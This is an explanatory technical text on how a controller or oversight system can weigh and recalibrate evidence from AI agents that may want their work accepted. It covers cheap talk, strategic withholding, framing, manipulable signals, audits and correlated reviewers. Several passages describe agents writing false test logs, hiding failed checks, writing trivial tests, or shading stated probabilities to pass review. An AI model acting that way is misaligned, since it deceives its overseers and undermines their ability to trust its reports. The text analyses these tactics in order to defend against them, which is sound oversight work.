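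Keeping older data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the cycling example, an engineer who pools all rounds with equal weight would see the share of wrong answers with an added log settle near 49% after a few refits. But old data hurts if the messages changed for some other reason, such as a new reviewing model.

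A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, a forecast of 0.5 + θ makes the coin land heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the frequency of heads it produces. A forecast of 0.83 raises the true frequency to only 0.77, so it is miscalibrated, but its expected Brier score is better (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin is easier to predict. If the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, and ε is small, the stable and best models are close together. Otherwise they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which refitting converges to the worst possible model.

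### What free talk can convey

If an agent can write a test log without running any tests, and nobody checks, the log is what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send and proves nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes such messages between an informed sender and a receiver whose interests differ. In every equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects an error in the proof and confirms that the theorem holds.

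Suppose a program's quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The controller wants its rating to equal the quality, the agent wants it to be 0.1 higher (a bias of 0.1), and each side's loss is the squared difference between the rating and the one it wants. The agent would not report exact quality truthfully, because it would add 0.1 to any report the controller believed. It would report truthfully if it could say only whether quality is above or below 0.3. The controller would then rate the two groups at their averages, 0.65 and 0.15. An agent with a program of quality 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, halfway between these, so it has no preference. Agents with better programs prefer the high rating, and agents with worse ones prefer the low rating. With a bias of 0.02, truthful reports can distinguish up to five ranges of quality. With a bias of 0.25 or more, reports convey no information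 about quality.

An agent that wants the controller to accept its program whether or not it works is in that last position. If a phrase raised the controller's probability that the program works, the agent would use it for bad programs as well as good ones, so full adaptation would lead to an equilibrium in which every phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reviewer that has never had a reason to influence this controller may still give useful opinions, and an engineer can measure how useful they are.

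### When silence is bad news

The conclusions change if the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have written "at least seven". They assume an unlabeled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

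*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result with a short argument about averages that also applies to a controller. An agent can always disclose everything it knows, so it will withhold evidence only if the controller's probability ends up at least as high as it would under full disclosure. If the controller understands the agent's strategy, its probabilities average to the base rate whether the agent withholds evidence or discloses everything. Since the probabilities under withholding have the same average as those under full disclosure and are never lower, the two sets must be identical, and the agent gains nothing by withholding.

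This argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: the controller can check every disclosed fact without using any resources, it knows what the agent could have disclosed, and it draws the skeptical conclusion from silence.

The controller may not know whether the agent had anything to disclose. Suppose the agent could run one of the earlier checks only half the time. Good programs pass this check 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. If the agent reports passes and stays silent about failures, silence has a likelihood ratio of (0.5 + 0.05)/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.73, which turns even odds into a probability of 0.42. Admitting a failure would lower the probability to 0.17, so an agent with a failed check prefers to stay silent, since the controller can't tell whether it ran the check. Milgrom notes that his result in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported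 everything I know", and he does not explore the case where the amount of data is unknown. A complete record of the agent's runs would let the controller verify that statement.

Sometimes the reader has room for only part of the evidence. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only k of N observations, there is an equilibrium in which the seller shows the k best and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose an agent has ten independent test scores between 0 and 1 and may show two. Good programs tend to score high and bad ones low, in such a way that a score of x has a likelihood ratio of x/(1 − x).[^a] The agent shows 0.9 and 0.8, which taken at face value have a ratio of 9 × 4 = 36. But the other eight scores were all at most 0.8, which has a chance of 0.64 per score for a good program and 0.96 for a bad one. The correct ratio is therefore

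$$36\times\left(\frac{0.64}{0.96}\right)^{8}\approx 1.4$$

If the two best scores are 0.9 and 0.7, the face value is still 21, but the correct ratio is 0.15, so the scores are strong evidence against the program even though they look good.

[^a]: The density of scores is 2x for good programs and 2(1 − x) for bad ones.

The skeptical conclusion also depends on the reader. If a controller treats silence as neutral, agents can hide their failures without penalty.

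### A sender that chooses framing as well as information

In the models above, receivers respond only to what a message implies about the facts. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds wording as a separate tool. The sender chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, before learning the facts of the case. The framing sets the receiver's prior belief through a process that need not follow Bayes' rule. The sender also commits to a rule for which signal to send in each state, such as larger discounts on some products than on others. The receiver knows this signalling rule and updates the framed prior by Bayes' rule.

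A small change in that prior can have a large effect. Suppose a prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the judge's prior for guilt is 0.33, a recommendation to convict raises it to 0.496, and the judge never convicts. If framing lifts the prior to one third, the same recommendation raises it to exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts in about two thirds of cases. (Dütting and colleagues' text swaps the rules for guilty and innocent defendants, but their numbers require the version given here.) Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when the signalling rule is fixed and some signal can occur in every state. A controller with an acceptance threshold is open to the same kind of jump.

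Finding even a nearly optimal framing is computationally hard in the worst case when the signalling rule is fixed. This is weak protection, because a sender can try a few hundred phrasings and keep the best. When the sender chooses framing and signals together, its best payoff changes smoothly with the prior, so a small error in predicting the receiver's reaction lowers its payoff only slightly.

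This kind of framing may affect a language model that judges text, but not a controller that stores its prior as a number. If an agent's usual tone moves a judge's prior from 0.5 to 0.6, it multiplies the odds by 1.5, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 then gives a posterior of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.8. An engineer who has measured this factor can divide it out, as long as the tone is the same for good and bad programs. If the agent adjusts its tone to the program, the tone is a signal, and Dütting and colleagues treat it as one. Their model assumes that the receiver knows the signalling rule, so it does not describe an agent that changes its rule without the receiver noticing.

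### Do language models allow for an opponent's strategy?

Poker tests this directly, because a bet is a message from someone who may want to mislead. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (2026), Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B for its beliefs about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 answers with two calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also updated on the opponent's actions by Bayes' rule. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only calculation, by a statistically clear but small margin of 0.014 on a distance measure that cannot exceed 1.

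The model changed its beliefs after bets, but the size of the changes was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (correlation about 0.06). The changes were also three to six times too large. The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17% when the correct value was 66%. A controller that treated these beliefs as posteriors would react strongly to bets while learning little from them.

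Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games, including a version of poker with three players and twenty cards. They trained linear classifiers to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' internal activations. In four of five tasks, these estimates were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. But the estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and they drifted away from Bayes' rule over long interactions.

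A model's activations may therefore hold information about a sender that its stated probability does not convey, and an engineer with access to them could use them as an input to the evidence model. Fluent explanations are a poor substitute, since *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) finds that models can describe plausible strategies and then fail to play them. Newer models may do better in all these respects, but until someone has measured that, estimating the sender's strategy from logged outcomes is safer than relying on a judge to infer it.

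### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

Refitting until the model is stable treats the senders' response as a given. A designer can also choose the weights with that response in mind. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model an agent with a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees only

$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

where β is the weight the designer puts on x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. A larger weight makes agents manipulate more, which makes x a worse guide to η.

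In their numerical example, quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and equally variable, and m is 1. A designer who fits the weight before anyone manipulates gets a weight of 1. By their formula, the average squared error is then 1.00, the same as from ignoring x altogether. Repeated refitting would settle at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The error is smallest, at 0.29, when the weight is 0.59. Most of the gain thus comes from taking manipulation into account at all, and deliberate underweighting adds a little more. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 helps because it noticeably improves the data and barely worsens how well the designer uses the data.

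The same holds for test logs. The next table uses the milder response described above, in which the share of wrong answers to which senders add a log equals the gap between the two stated probabilities.

| Policy | Stated probability with / without a log | Share of wrong answers that add a log | Actual frequency with / without a log | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.80 / 0.20 | 60% | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.304 |
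| Ignore logs | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0% | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Refit until stable | 0.63 / 0.28 | 35% | 0.63 / 0.28 | 0.222 |
| Commit to a smaller gap | 0.60 / 0.36 | 24% | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.215 |

The policy with the best Brier score is not calibrated. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to answers that are right 67% of the time, and this understatement discourages additional senders from adding logs. If an engineer recalibrates the policy, the stated probability will rise, more senders will add logs, and the system will return to the stable point, where it is calibrated but less accurate. The designer must therefore be able to commit to the lower weight despite the miscalibration.

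The designer also has to know how strongly senders respond, which usually means trying several weights and watching what the senders do. Frankel and Kartik assume linear rules and a designer who cares about quality but not gaming ability. If low-quality senders are the most inclined to manipulate, the best weight can exceed the one fitted before manipulation began, although it remains below every positive weight at which refitting would settle. If better senders always find it easier to produce a good signal, the signal can fully reveal quality despite the manipulation, and underweighting then has no benefit.

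### Checks and payments

A controller that can verify logs has less need to discount them. Suppose the sender gains G from a false log that goes unnoticed and loses L if the controller catches it. If the controller reruns a random share v of logs and catches every false one among them, adding a false log benefits the sender on average only when (1 − v)G > vL. If L is four times G, rerunning one log in five removes the incentive. The penalty must affect whatever shapes the agent's behavior, such as its training reward or a developer's decision to keep using it. A later section covers audits in more detail.

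Rerunning the tests in a log can show that they pass, but not that they were good tests. An agent with a wrong answer can write trivial tests, pass them and attach a genuine log. The controller should therefore choose the tests itself. *Test Design under Falsification*, by Skreta and Perez-Richet, studies how to design a test when an agent can falsify its inputs, but only with some effort or penalty. This case lies between claims an agent can make freely and proof.

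Where the outcome becomes known later, a designer can pay senders by a proper score, but most agents also gain when the controller accepts their work. Suppose an agent with true belief θ states probability p, loses S times its Brier score and gains B for each unit of stated probability. It maximizes

$$-S\,(p-\theta)^2+Bp$$

up to a constant, which gives p = θ + B/(2S). With S = 5 and B = 1, it overstates by 0.1. A controller that knows both numbers can subtract the bias, except near 1, where reports bunch together.

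A reward that depends on a threshold does more damage. If the agent instead earns 0.2 for stating at least 0.9, every agent with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9 gains by stating exactly 0.9, and the controller can no longer tell them apart. The score has to outweigh whatever else the agent gains from the decision. Grossman reaches a related conclusion about warranties. When buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down, a seller who refuses a full guarantee reveals that the product is worse than it seems. His argument assumes that breakdowns depend only on the product's quality, and an agent could offer a similar guarantee only if it had something to lose.

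Proper scores can be computed only when outcomes are known, whereas the Bayesian Truth Serum is designed for questions whose answers nobody will check. As *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes it, each participant gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will agree. The method then identifies answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 60% of voters say that a program is correct, but the group expected 75%. "Incorrect" is then surprisingly popular, with 40% of the vote instead of the expected 25%, and a rule based on this idea picks it over the majority's answer.

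Liu tested this in 2026 in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, using four language models that judged 871 code-review items. Every version of the method was less accurate than a simple majority vote. The gap was only about one percentage point but statistically significant, and a smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and reasoning questions showed the same pattern. Liu attributes the failure to the models' shared training data, which makes their errors overlap, and to a lack of coherent beliefs behind their stated confidences.

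The method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 21 to 32% compared with majority vote. Liu explains that the method pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle. That can lower ECE without adding information, so a proper scoring rule would be a better test of whether the probabilities improved.

These models were not rewarded based on the result, so the experiment tests the truth serum as a way to combine votes, not as an incentive. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum score as a training reward, which is closer to its original purpose. The truth serum's theory assumes that respondents share a Bayesian view of how answers are distributed and that each has a private signal, but models trained on largely the same data may have little private information.

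### Senders with opposed interests

A designer can also make senders compete. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can lead even a naive reader to the choice they would make with full information, provided that the facts are verifiable and that, whenever the reader is about to choose wrongly, some informed party prefers the full-information choice. In the earlier example with three checks, a controller that multiplies only the reported ratios gets 0.76 when the program's author leaves out the failure of check 3. If another agent earns a reward for each verified failure it finds, it reports that failure, and the same multiplication gives the correct 0.39 without the controller having to reason about either agent's motives.

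The critic must have access to the same results as the author, enough skill to find the failure, and a reward that does not depend on the program being accepted. If the two agents run on the same model, the critic may overlook the same mistakes as the author.

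## Combining several messages

Two agents that overlook the same mistakes send overlapping evidence. A controller that multiplies their likelihood ratios assumes the messages do not overlap and each ratio is correct. Multiplication turns small violations of either assumption into large errors.

Suppose five reviewers approve a program, and the controller assigns each approval a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, it computes odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 that the program works. If the approvals are independent but each has a true ratio of 2, the correct odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1. The controller predicts that one such program in 1,025 will fail, but one in 33 does. If each ratio of 4 is correct but all five reviewers repeat a single observation, the correct odds are 4 to 1, and one program in five fails.

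The exact rule for several messages conditions each one on those before it:

$$\frac{P(z_1,\dots,z_n\mid Y=1)}{P(z_1,\dots,z_n\mid Y=0)}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(z_t\mid Y=1,\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})}{P(z_t\mid Y=0,\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})}$$

A message therefore counts only for the evidence it adds to the earlier messages. A copy has a ratio of 1 because it agrees with the original whether the program is good or bad. The controller's shortcut ignores the earlier messages when it computes each ratio, which is correct if the verdicts are independent among good programs and also among bad ones.

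### Where dependence comes from

Papamarkou and colleagues name several sources of dependence. Agents may run on the same base model, share a prompt or training data, or retrieve the same documents. A controller may also ask one agent repeatedly, and human opinions may be correlated with those of AI agents. Papamarkou and colleagues describe their product of separate factors as a composite likelihood, which approximates the true joint likelihood.

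The overlap is often partial. For example, suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, but the second repeats the first's verdict on a random half of all programs. After the first has approved a program, the second approves it with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.6 if it is bad. The second approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the two approvals together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6, instead of the 16 they would have if the verdicts were independent. A rejection after an approval keeps its full ratio of 1/4, because the second reviewer disagrees only when it has judged the program independently.

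An engineer can find this overlap in a log that records outcomes. Here, 12% of bad programs get approval from both reviewers, three times the 4% expected if the reviewers were independent. The engineer has to make this comparison separately for good and bad programs, because even independent reviewers often agree when both are right.

When several agents report on the same document, their combined reports can't provide more evidence than the document itself. Suppose five agents find the same page of documentation, which is favorable for 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, and each agent independently reports its content correctly 90% of the time. One favorable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26 = 2.85. A controller that multiplies five of these ratios reaches odds of 187 to 1. The correct odds are almost exactly 4 to 1, because additional reports only make it more certain that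 the page is favorable, and a favorable page has a ratio of 4.

The calculation that gives 4 treats the content of the page as an additional unknown. For repeated messages from one agent, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest either a similar approach, with a hidden variable for the errors the messages share, or giving the evidence model the earlier messages as input. Either way, the engineer needs past cases in which the messages occurred together, because separate records for each agent do not show how often the agents fail on the same program. Papamarkou and colleagues list pooling evidence from agents that share a model or retrieval system as an open research problem.

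### Tempering

Tempering raises each ratio to a power α. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 4 becomes 2, and five approvals together give 32 to 1. With α = 0.2, the same ratio becomes about 1.32, and five approvals give 4 to 1.

| What the five approvals are | Right odds | Odds with α = 1 | Odds with α = 0.5 | Odds with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a true ratio of 2 | 32 | 1024 | 32 | 4 |
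| Copies of one observation with a ratio of 4 | 4 | 1024 | 32 | 4 |
| Independent, each with a true ratio of 1/2 | 1/32 | 1024 | 32 | 4 |

The controller receives the same five messages in every row, so it cannot use them to choose an exponent. No positive exponent corrects the last row, because tempering can move the controller back toward its prior but never past it. This row resembles the earlier case of the agent that reports passes and hides failures. An engineer with enough outcomes to discover that a ratio points in the wrong direction can refit it directly.

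The right exponent also depends on how many messages arrive. For the two reviewers that agree too often, an exponent of 0.65 gives the correct odds for any pair of verdicts, but a single verdict needs an exponent of 1. It is therefore better to choose the exponents that minimize log loss on whole sets of messages from past cases. Scoring each message alone would give full weight to each of five exact copies of a calibrated message.

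### Weights from an agent's record

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the exponents could come from each agent's past log loss:

$$L_i=\sum_{s:\,i_s=i}-\log q_i(y_s\mid z_s),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{e^{-\beta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta L_j}},\qquad \alpha_i=\alpha_{\max}\,\tilde w_i$$

Here L_i is the total loss of agent i's evidence model over the past tasks on which the controller consulted that agent. The parameter β determines how strongly differences in loss affect the weights, and α_max is the largest exponent the designer allows.

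Because L_i is a sum, an agent loses weight every time the controller consults it, even when its messages are useful. Suppose two agents each have an average loss of 0.5, but the controller has consulted the first 100 times and the second 20 times. Their totals are 50 and 10, so with β = 0.1 the first agent gets about 1/55 of the second's weight. A new agent has a total of zero and starts with the largest weight. Scoring every agent on the same tasks would avoid this.

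The weights also sum to 1, so they only compare agents with each other. Five equally good agents each get an exponent of α_max/5. With α_max = 1 that is 0.2, which is right if the agents are copies of one another and far too low if they are independent. If all five get worse by the same amount, their weights do not change.

The weights respond slowly when one reliable agent changes. Suppose reviewer A is right about 80% of both good and bad programs and reviewer B about 70%, and both judge every program. With accurate evidence models, their average losses are 0.50 and 0.61, so A's lead grows by 0.11 per task and reaches about 110 after 1,000 tasks. Then A starts to approve everything. Its evidence model still gives each program a 0.8 probability of passing, but only half of them pass, so A's average loss rises to 0.92. The lead now shrinks by 0.31 per task, and B needs about 360 tasks to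 catch up. Until then, A has the larger exponent even though its approvals carry no information.

After a good record of 200 tasks, the delay would be about 72 tasks. The delay is proportional to the length of the record, and β does not affect when the weights cross. A designer can shorten the delay by multiplying the old total by 0.98 before adding each new loss, which lets B overtake A after about 16 tasks however long A's record was. The weights then depend mainly on the last 50 or so tasks, so they fluctuate more by chance. In either version, a loss is added to the total only once the outcome is known.

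### What the theory of tempered updates guarantees

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive updates of this form from a trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to earlier beliefs. For the controller, this means choosing the new probabilities r to minimize

$$\alpha\sum_y r(y)\,[-\log \ell(y;z)]+\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{r_{t-1}(y)}$$

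The first sum is small when r gives high probability to outcomes that fit the message. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far r is from the old probabilities. The minimum is the tempered update, in which r(y) is proportional to r_{t-1}(y) ℓ(y;z)^α. The controller keeps its old probabilities when α = 0 and puts nearly all its probability on the outcome that fits best when α is very large.

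Bissiri and colleagues show that updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once only if the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A controller that counts one observation five times still meets this consistency requirement, because it reaches odds of 1024 to 1 whether the copies arrive together or separately.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that the result of such an update is a belief in the usual sense only if the loss equals the negative log-likelihood of some probability model, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they treat the result as a rule for choosing actions at random, and the analyst has to set the exponent by some other method.

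A tempered yes-or-no verdict passes this test. With an exponent of 0.5, the example reviewer's approvals have a ratio of 2 and its rejections a ratio of 1/2. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same result for a reviewer that approves two thirds of good programs and one third of bad ones. Tempering is equivalent to believing that the reviewer is weaker than estimated from the log. The controller is calibrated if the reviewer is that weak, and checking this requires observed outcomes.

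Other work studies what an exponent does when the statistical model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) used data with varying noise to fit regression models that assume constant noise. As the sample grew, Bayesian updating favored worse models with more dimensions. Their method, SafeBayes, learns the exponent from the data and tends to select a small one when this problem appears. They call its results on their data encouraging.

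De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, prove a guarantee for a wider family of regression models. With a suitable exponent, the updated beliefs concentrate around the model's best approximation to the truth if the tails of the true distribution meet a certain condition. Choosing the exponent is difficult. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that nobody can know in practice how small it has to be. In a supplement to their study, Grünwald and van Ommen add that for some kinds of wrong model, neither tempering nor SafeBayes works.

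A model that rests on a wrong assumption can be miscalibrated even when it fits the data as closely as that assumption allows. Suppose an engineer assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad programs, but the reviewer approves 95% of good programs and 60% of bad ones. If half of the programs are good, the closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the engineer's assumption has a reviewer that is right 67.5% of the time. Even with unlimited data, this model puts the probability that a program is good at 0.675 if it was approved and 0.325 if it was rejected, while the true probabilities are 0.61 and 0.11.

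These results also concern parameters that a statistician learns from many observations, whereas a controller judges one program from a few messages. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that in moderate-to-large samples the exponent has no meaningful effect on such a model's predictions. It does affect the controller's conclusions, because the log odds the controller gains from a set of messages are always proportional to α. Halving α, for example, turns 1024 to 1 into 32 to 1.

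### Capped ratios

A designer can also limit each ratio. With a cap of 10 (and a floor of 1/10), the reviewer whose eight phrases of praise gave a ratio of 256 raises the controller's probability from 0.5 to 0.91 instead of 0.996. This protects against a single extreme value, including one that the evidence model produced by extrapolating far beyond its log.

The cap doesn't affect the five approvals, because each has a ratio of 4, which is already below the cap. Five messages at the cap still combine to 100,000 to 1, and a sender can split one long message into several. Capping each sender's total for a task stops a sender from gaining by splitting messages, but several agents that share a model can still exceed that cap together. In that case, the cap has to apply to the whole group's total.

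One way to choose a cap is to set it low enough that no single source can trigger an action that risks a large loss. With a loss of 9 for shipping a failing program and 1 for another check, the controller should ship only when the odds of a pass exceed 8 to 1. From even odds, a source whose likelihood ratio is capped at 4 cannot reach that threshold alone, but two such sources can. However, the cap also makes the controller underweight strong evidence that is genuine, such as a result from a reliable test suite with a true ratio of 100.

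An exponent that shrinks as messages accumulate limits the total instead. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a result by Miller and Dunson, who allow for a discrepancy between the observed data and the ideal data the model describes. Their approximate update uses the exponent 1/(1 + N/b), where N is the number of observations and b is a constant. With b = 1.25, five approvals with a ratio of 4 each get an exponent of 0.2 and give odds of 4 to 1. No number of these approvals can raise the odds above 5.7 to 1. The update gives the same 4 to 1 even if the five approvals are independent, so this limit is useful mainly where errors are shared.

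### Forecasts that take earlier messages into account

Evidence can also overlap when agents read each other's messages. Suppose one agent has evidence with a ratio of 4 and states a probability of 0.8. A second agent has independent evidence of the same strength, combines it with the first agent's forecast, and states 16/17, or about 0.94. A controller that treats these forecasts as separate ratios of 4 and 16 gets odds of 64 to 1 because it counts the first agent's evidence twice. It should use only the second forecast.

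This works only if the second agent has combined the evidence correctly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, use a condition for this called conversation calibration. The first forecast must be calibrated, and each later forecast must satisfy

$$P(a^*=a\mid \hat p_k,\hat p_{k-1})=\hat p_k(a)$$

where a* is the correct action and p̂_k is the forecast in round k. Among all cases in which the second agent states 0.94, the outcome must occur 94% of the time whatever the first agent said. A forecast that stays calibrated when someone also conditions on another forecast is called cross-calibrated, and conversation calibration applies this to each message and the one before it.

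Shi and colleagues show in a small model why probabilities are worth sending. Three hidden values b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

$$0.5+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

and otherwise action 0 is correct. Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. Alice first states 0.70, because the terms that involve b₂ average to zero for her. Bob infers b₁ from her forecast and states 0.55. Alice infers b₂ from his and states 0.45, the correct probability given everything that both agents know. If they had exchanged only their preferred actions, Alice would have named action 1, and so would Bob, since 0.55 is above one half. Alice would have learned nothing about b₂ and repeated action 1. With these coefficients, an exchange of actions ends in the worse choice a quarter of the time.

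The same argument works for longer chains if every possible history leads to a different probability, so that one number is enough to recover all earlier steps. Each message then adds one hidden value, and the forecast after the last round uses all the agents' information.

Language models do not report such exact posteriors. Shi and colleagues model two common errors with the formula

$$\hat p_k=\tfrac12+c\,(p_k-\tfrac12)+\lambda\,(p_{k-1}-\tfrac12)$$

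where p_k is the correct posterior, c stretches or shrinks the agent's confidence, and λ pulls its report toward the previous one. An engineer can correct these reports by fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the pair (p̂_k, p_{k-1}) with a strictly proper loss, one that only the true probability minimizes. Their theorem states that in the chain model, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this correction recovers p_k exactly and is conversation-calibrated.

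A correction may need the previous message to recover the sender's posterior. Suppose c and λ are both 0.5 in Alice's second report above. Her posterior is 0.45 and Bob's forecast was 0.55, so she states 0.50. She would also state 0.50 if her posterior were 0.55 and his forecast had been 0.45. A correction that uses only her report has to leave it at 0.50, but one that also uses Bob's forecast can return 0.45 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

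The theorem assumes that the previous message was the ideal posterior and that the distortion is invertible, meaning that for a given previous message, different posteriors always produce different reports. The formula is invertible whenever c is above zero, and the theorem also holds for any other invertible distortion. The distortion is not invertible if an agent repeats the previous forecast (c = 0) or rounds every belief between 0.7 and 0.9 up to 0.9. In these cases, refitting on unlimited data would still give calibrated probabilities, but it could not recover the information lost in the reports.

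Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents saw a random half of the cells, and they exchanged messages for four rounds before every move. One wrong move ended the attempt. Small networks trained for this task solved more mazes with each round of messages when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged only moves. When Shi and colleagues distorted the probabilities with the formula above, performance collapsed. If the distortion affected only confidence, a correction based on the current report alone recovered a substantial part of the loss. If it also included the pull toward the previous report, a correction that used both reports recovered nearly all of it.

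Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini without training them on mazes. Exchanging stated probabilities worked only slightly better than exchanging moves for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three models. They then fitted corrections to the stated probabilities on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others, with ten attempts at each. After four rounds, every model's average success rate was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with uncorrected ones. Calibration errors also fell for all four models.

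A small gain in accuracy per move can double the success rate, because an attempt succeeds only if every move is right. The shortest possible route has ten moves, and if all of them are equally hard and independent, a 7% improvement in accuracy per move is enough. Part of the gain also came from the mazes' layout. The start was in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with equal chances of down and right. This rule did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano. The fitted correction did slightly better for GPT-5, which is modest evidence that it had learned more than how common each move is.

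Shi and colleagues also tested two alternatives to corrected probabilities. The first used the frequency of each move across ten responses from a model. This did about as well as the correction for GPT-4.1-mini and worse for GPT-5.4-nano, and it needed ten times as many responses. The second gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano their partner's full response, which was less useful to them than a corrected probability. They solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole maze.

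Nobody tested these corrections under distribution shift or between agents with opposed interests. The training and test mazes came from the same generator, both agents wanted to solve the maze, and Shi and colleagues list trust between agents among the issues they did not address. Even when a distortion is invertible, the correction can fail if the distortion changes after the correction is fitted. Suppose Alice stops distorting her reports and correctly states 0.45 after Bob's 0.55. A correction that still assumes c = λ = 0.5 would change her forecast to 0.35.

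## Recalibration with and without new outcome labels

Recalibration fits a map from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, so it needs past cases with known outcomes. After a shift, a controller often has many new messages but no outcomes for them yet. An engineer can then reuse the old outcomes only if part of the old relation between messages and outcomes still holds.

### Three corrections for the same scores

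Suppose a log contains 400 programs, and a reviewer gave each program one of four probabilities of passing, using each probability for 100 programs. The next table shows how many passed and how three standard corrections adjust the reviewer's stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | Programs that passed | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
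| 0.75 | 48 of 100 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 46 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.96 | 87 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Brier score: 0.284 | | 0.232 | 0.201 | 0.191 |

Temperature and Platt scaling both work on the log odds of the stated probability s:

$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\big(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\big)$$

Here logit converts a probability to log odds, and σ converts log odds back to a probability. The engineer picks the parameters that minimize log loss on the logged programs, which gives T = 3.6 for temperature scaling and a = 0.84, b = −1.39 for Platt scaling. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities toward or away from 0.5, so it leaves the first row at 0.50 although 19% of those programs passed. Platt scaling's extra parameter b shifts all the log odds by the same amount.

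Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as finding the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The observed frequencies for the reviewer's 0.75 and 0.90 are in the wrong order here, so isotonic regression merges the two and assigns both their joint frequency of 0.47. It always fits the log it is fitted to at least as closely as any other non-decreasing map, but with few cases it also fits noise. Temperature scaling is the least flexible of the three methods, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was surprisingly often the most effective for neural networks.

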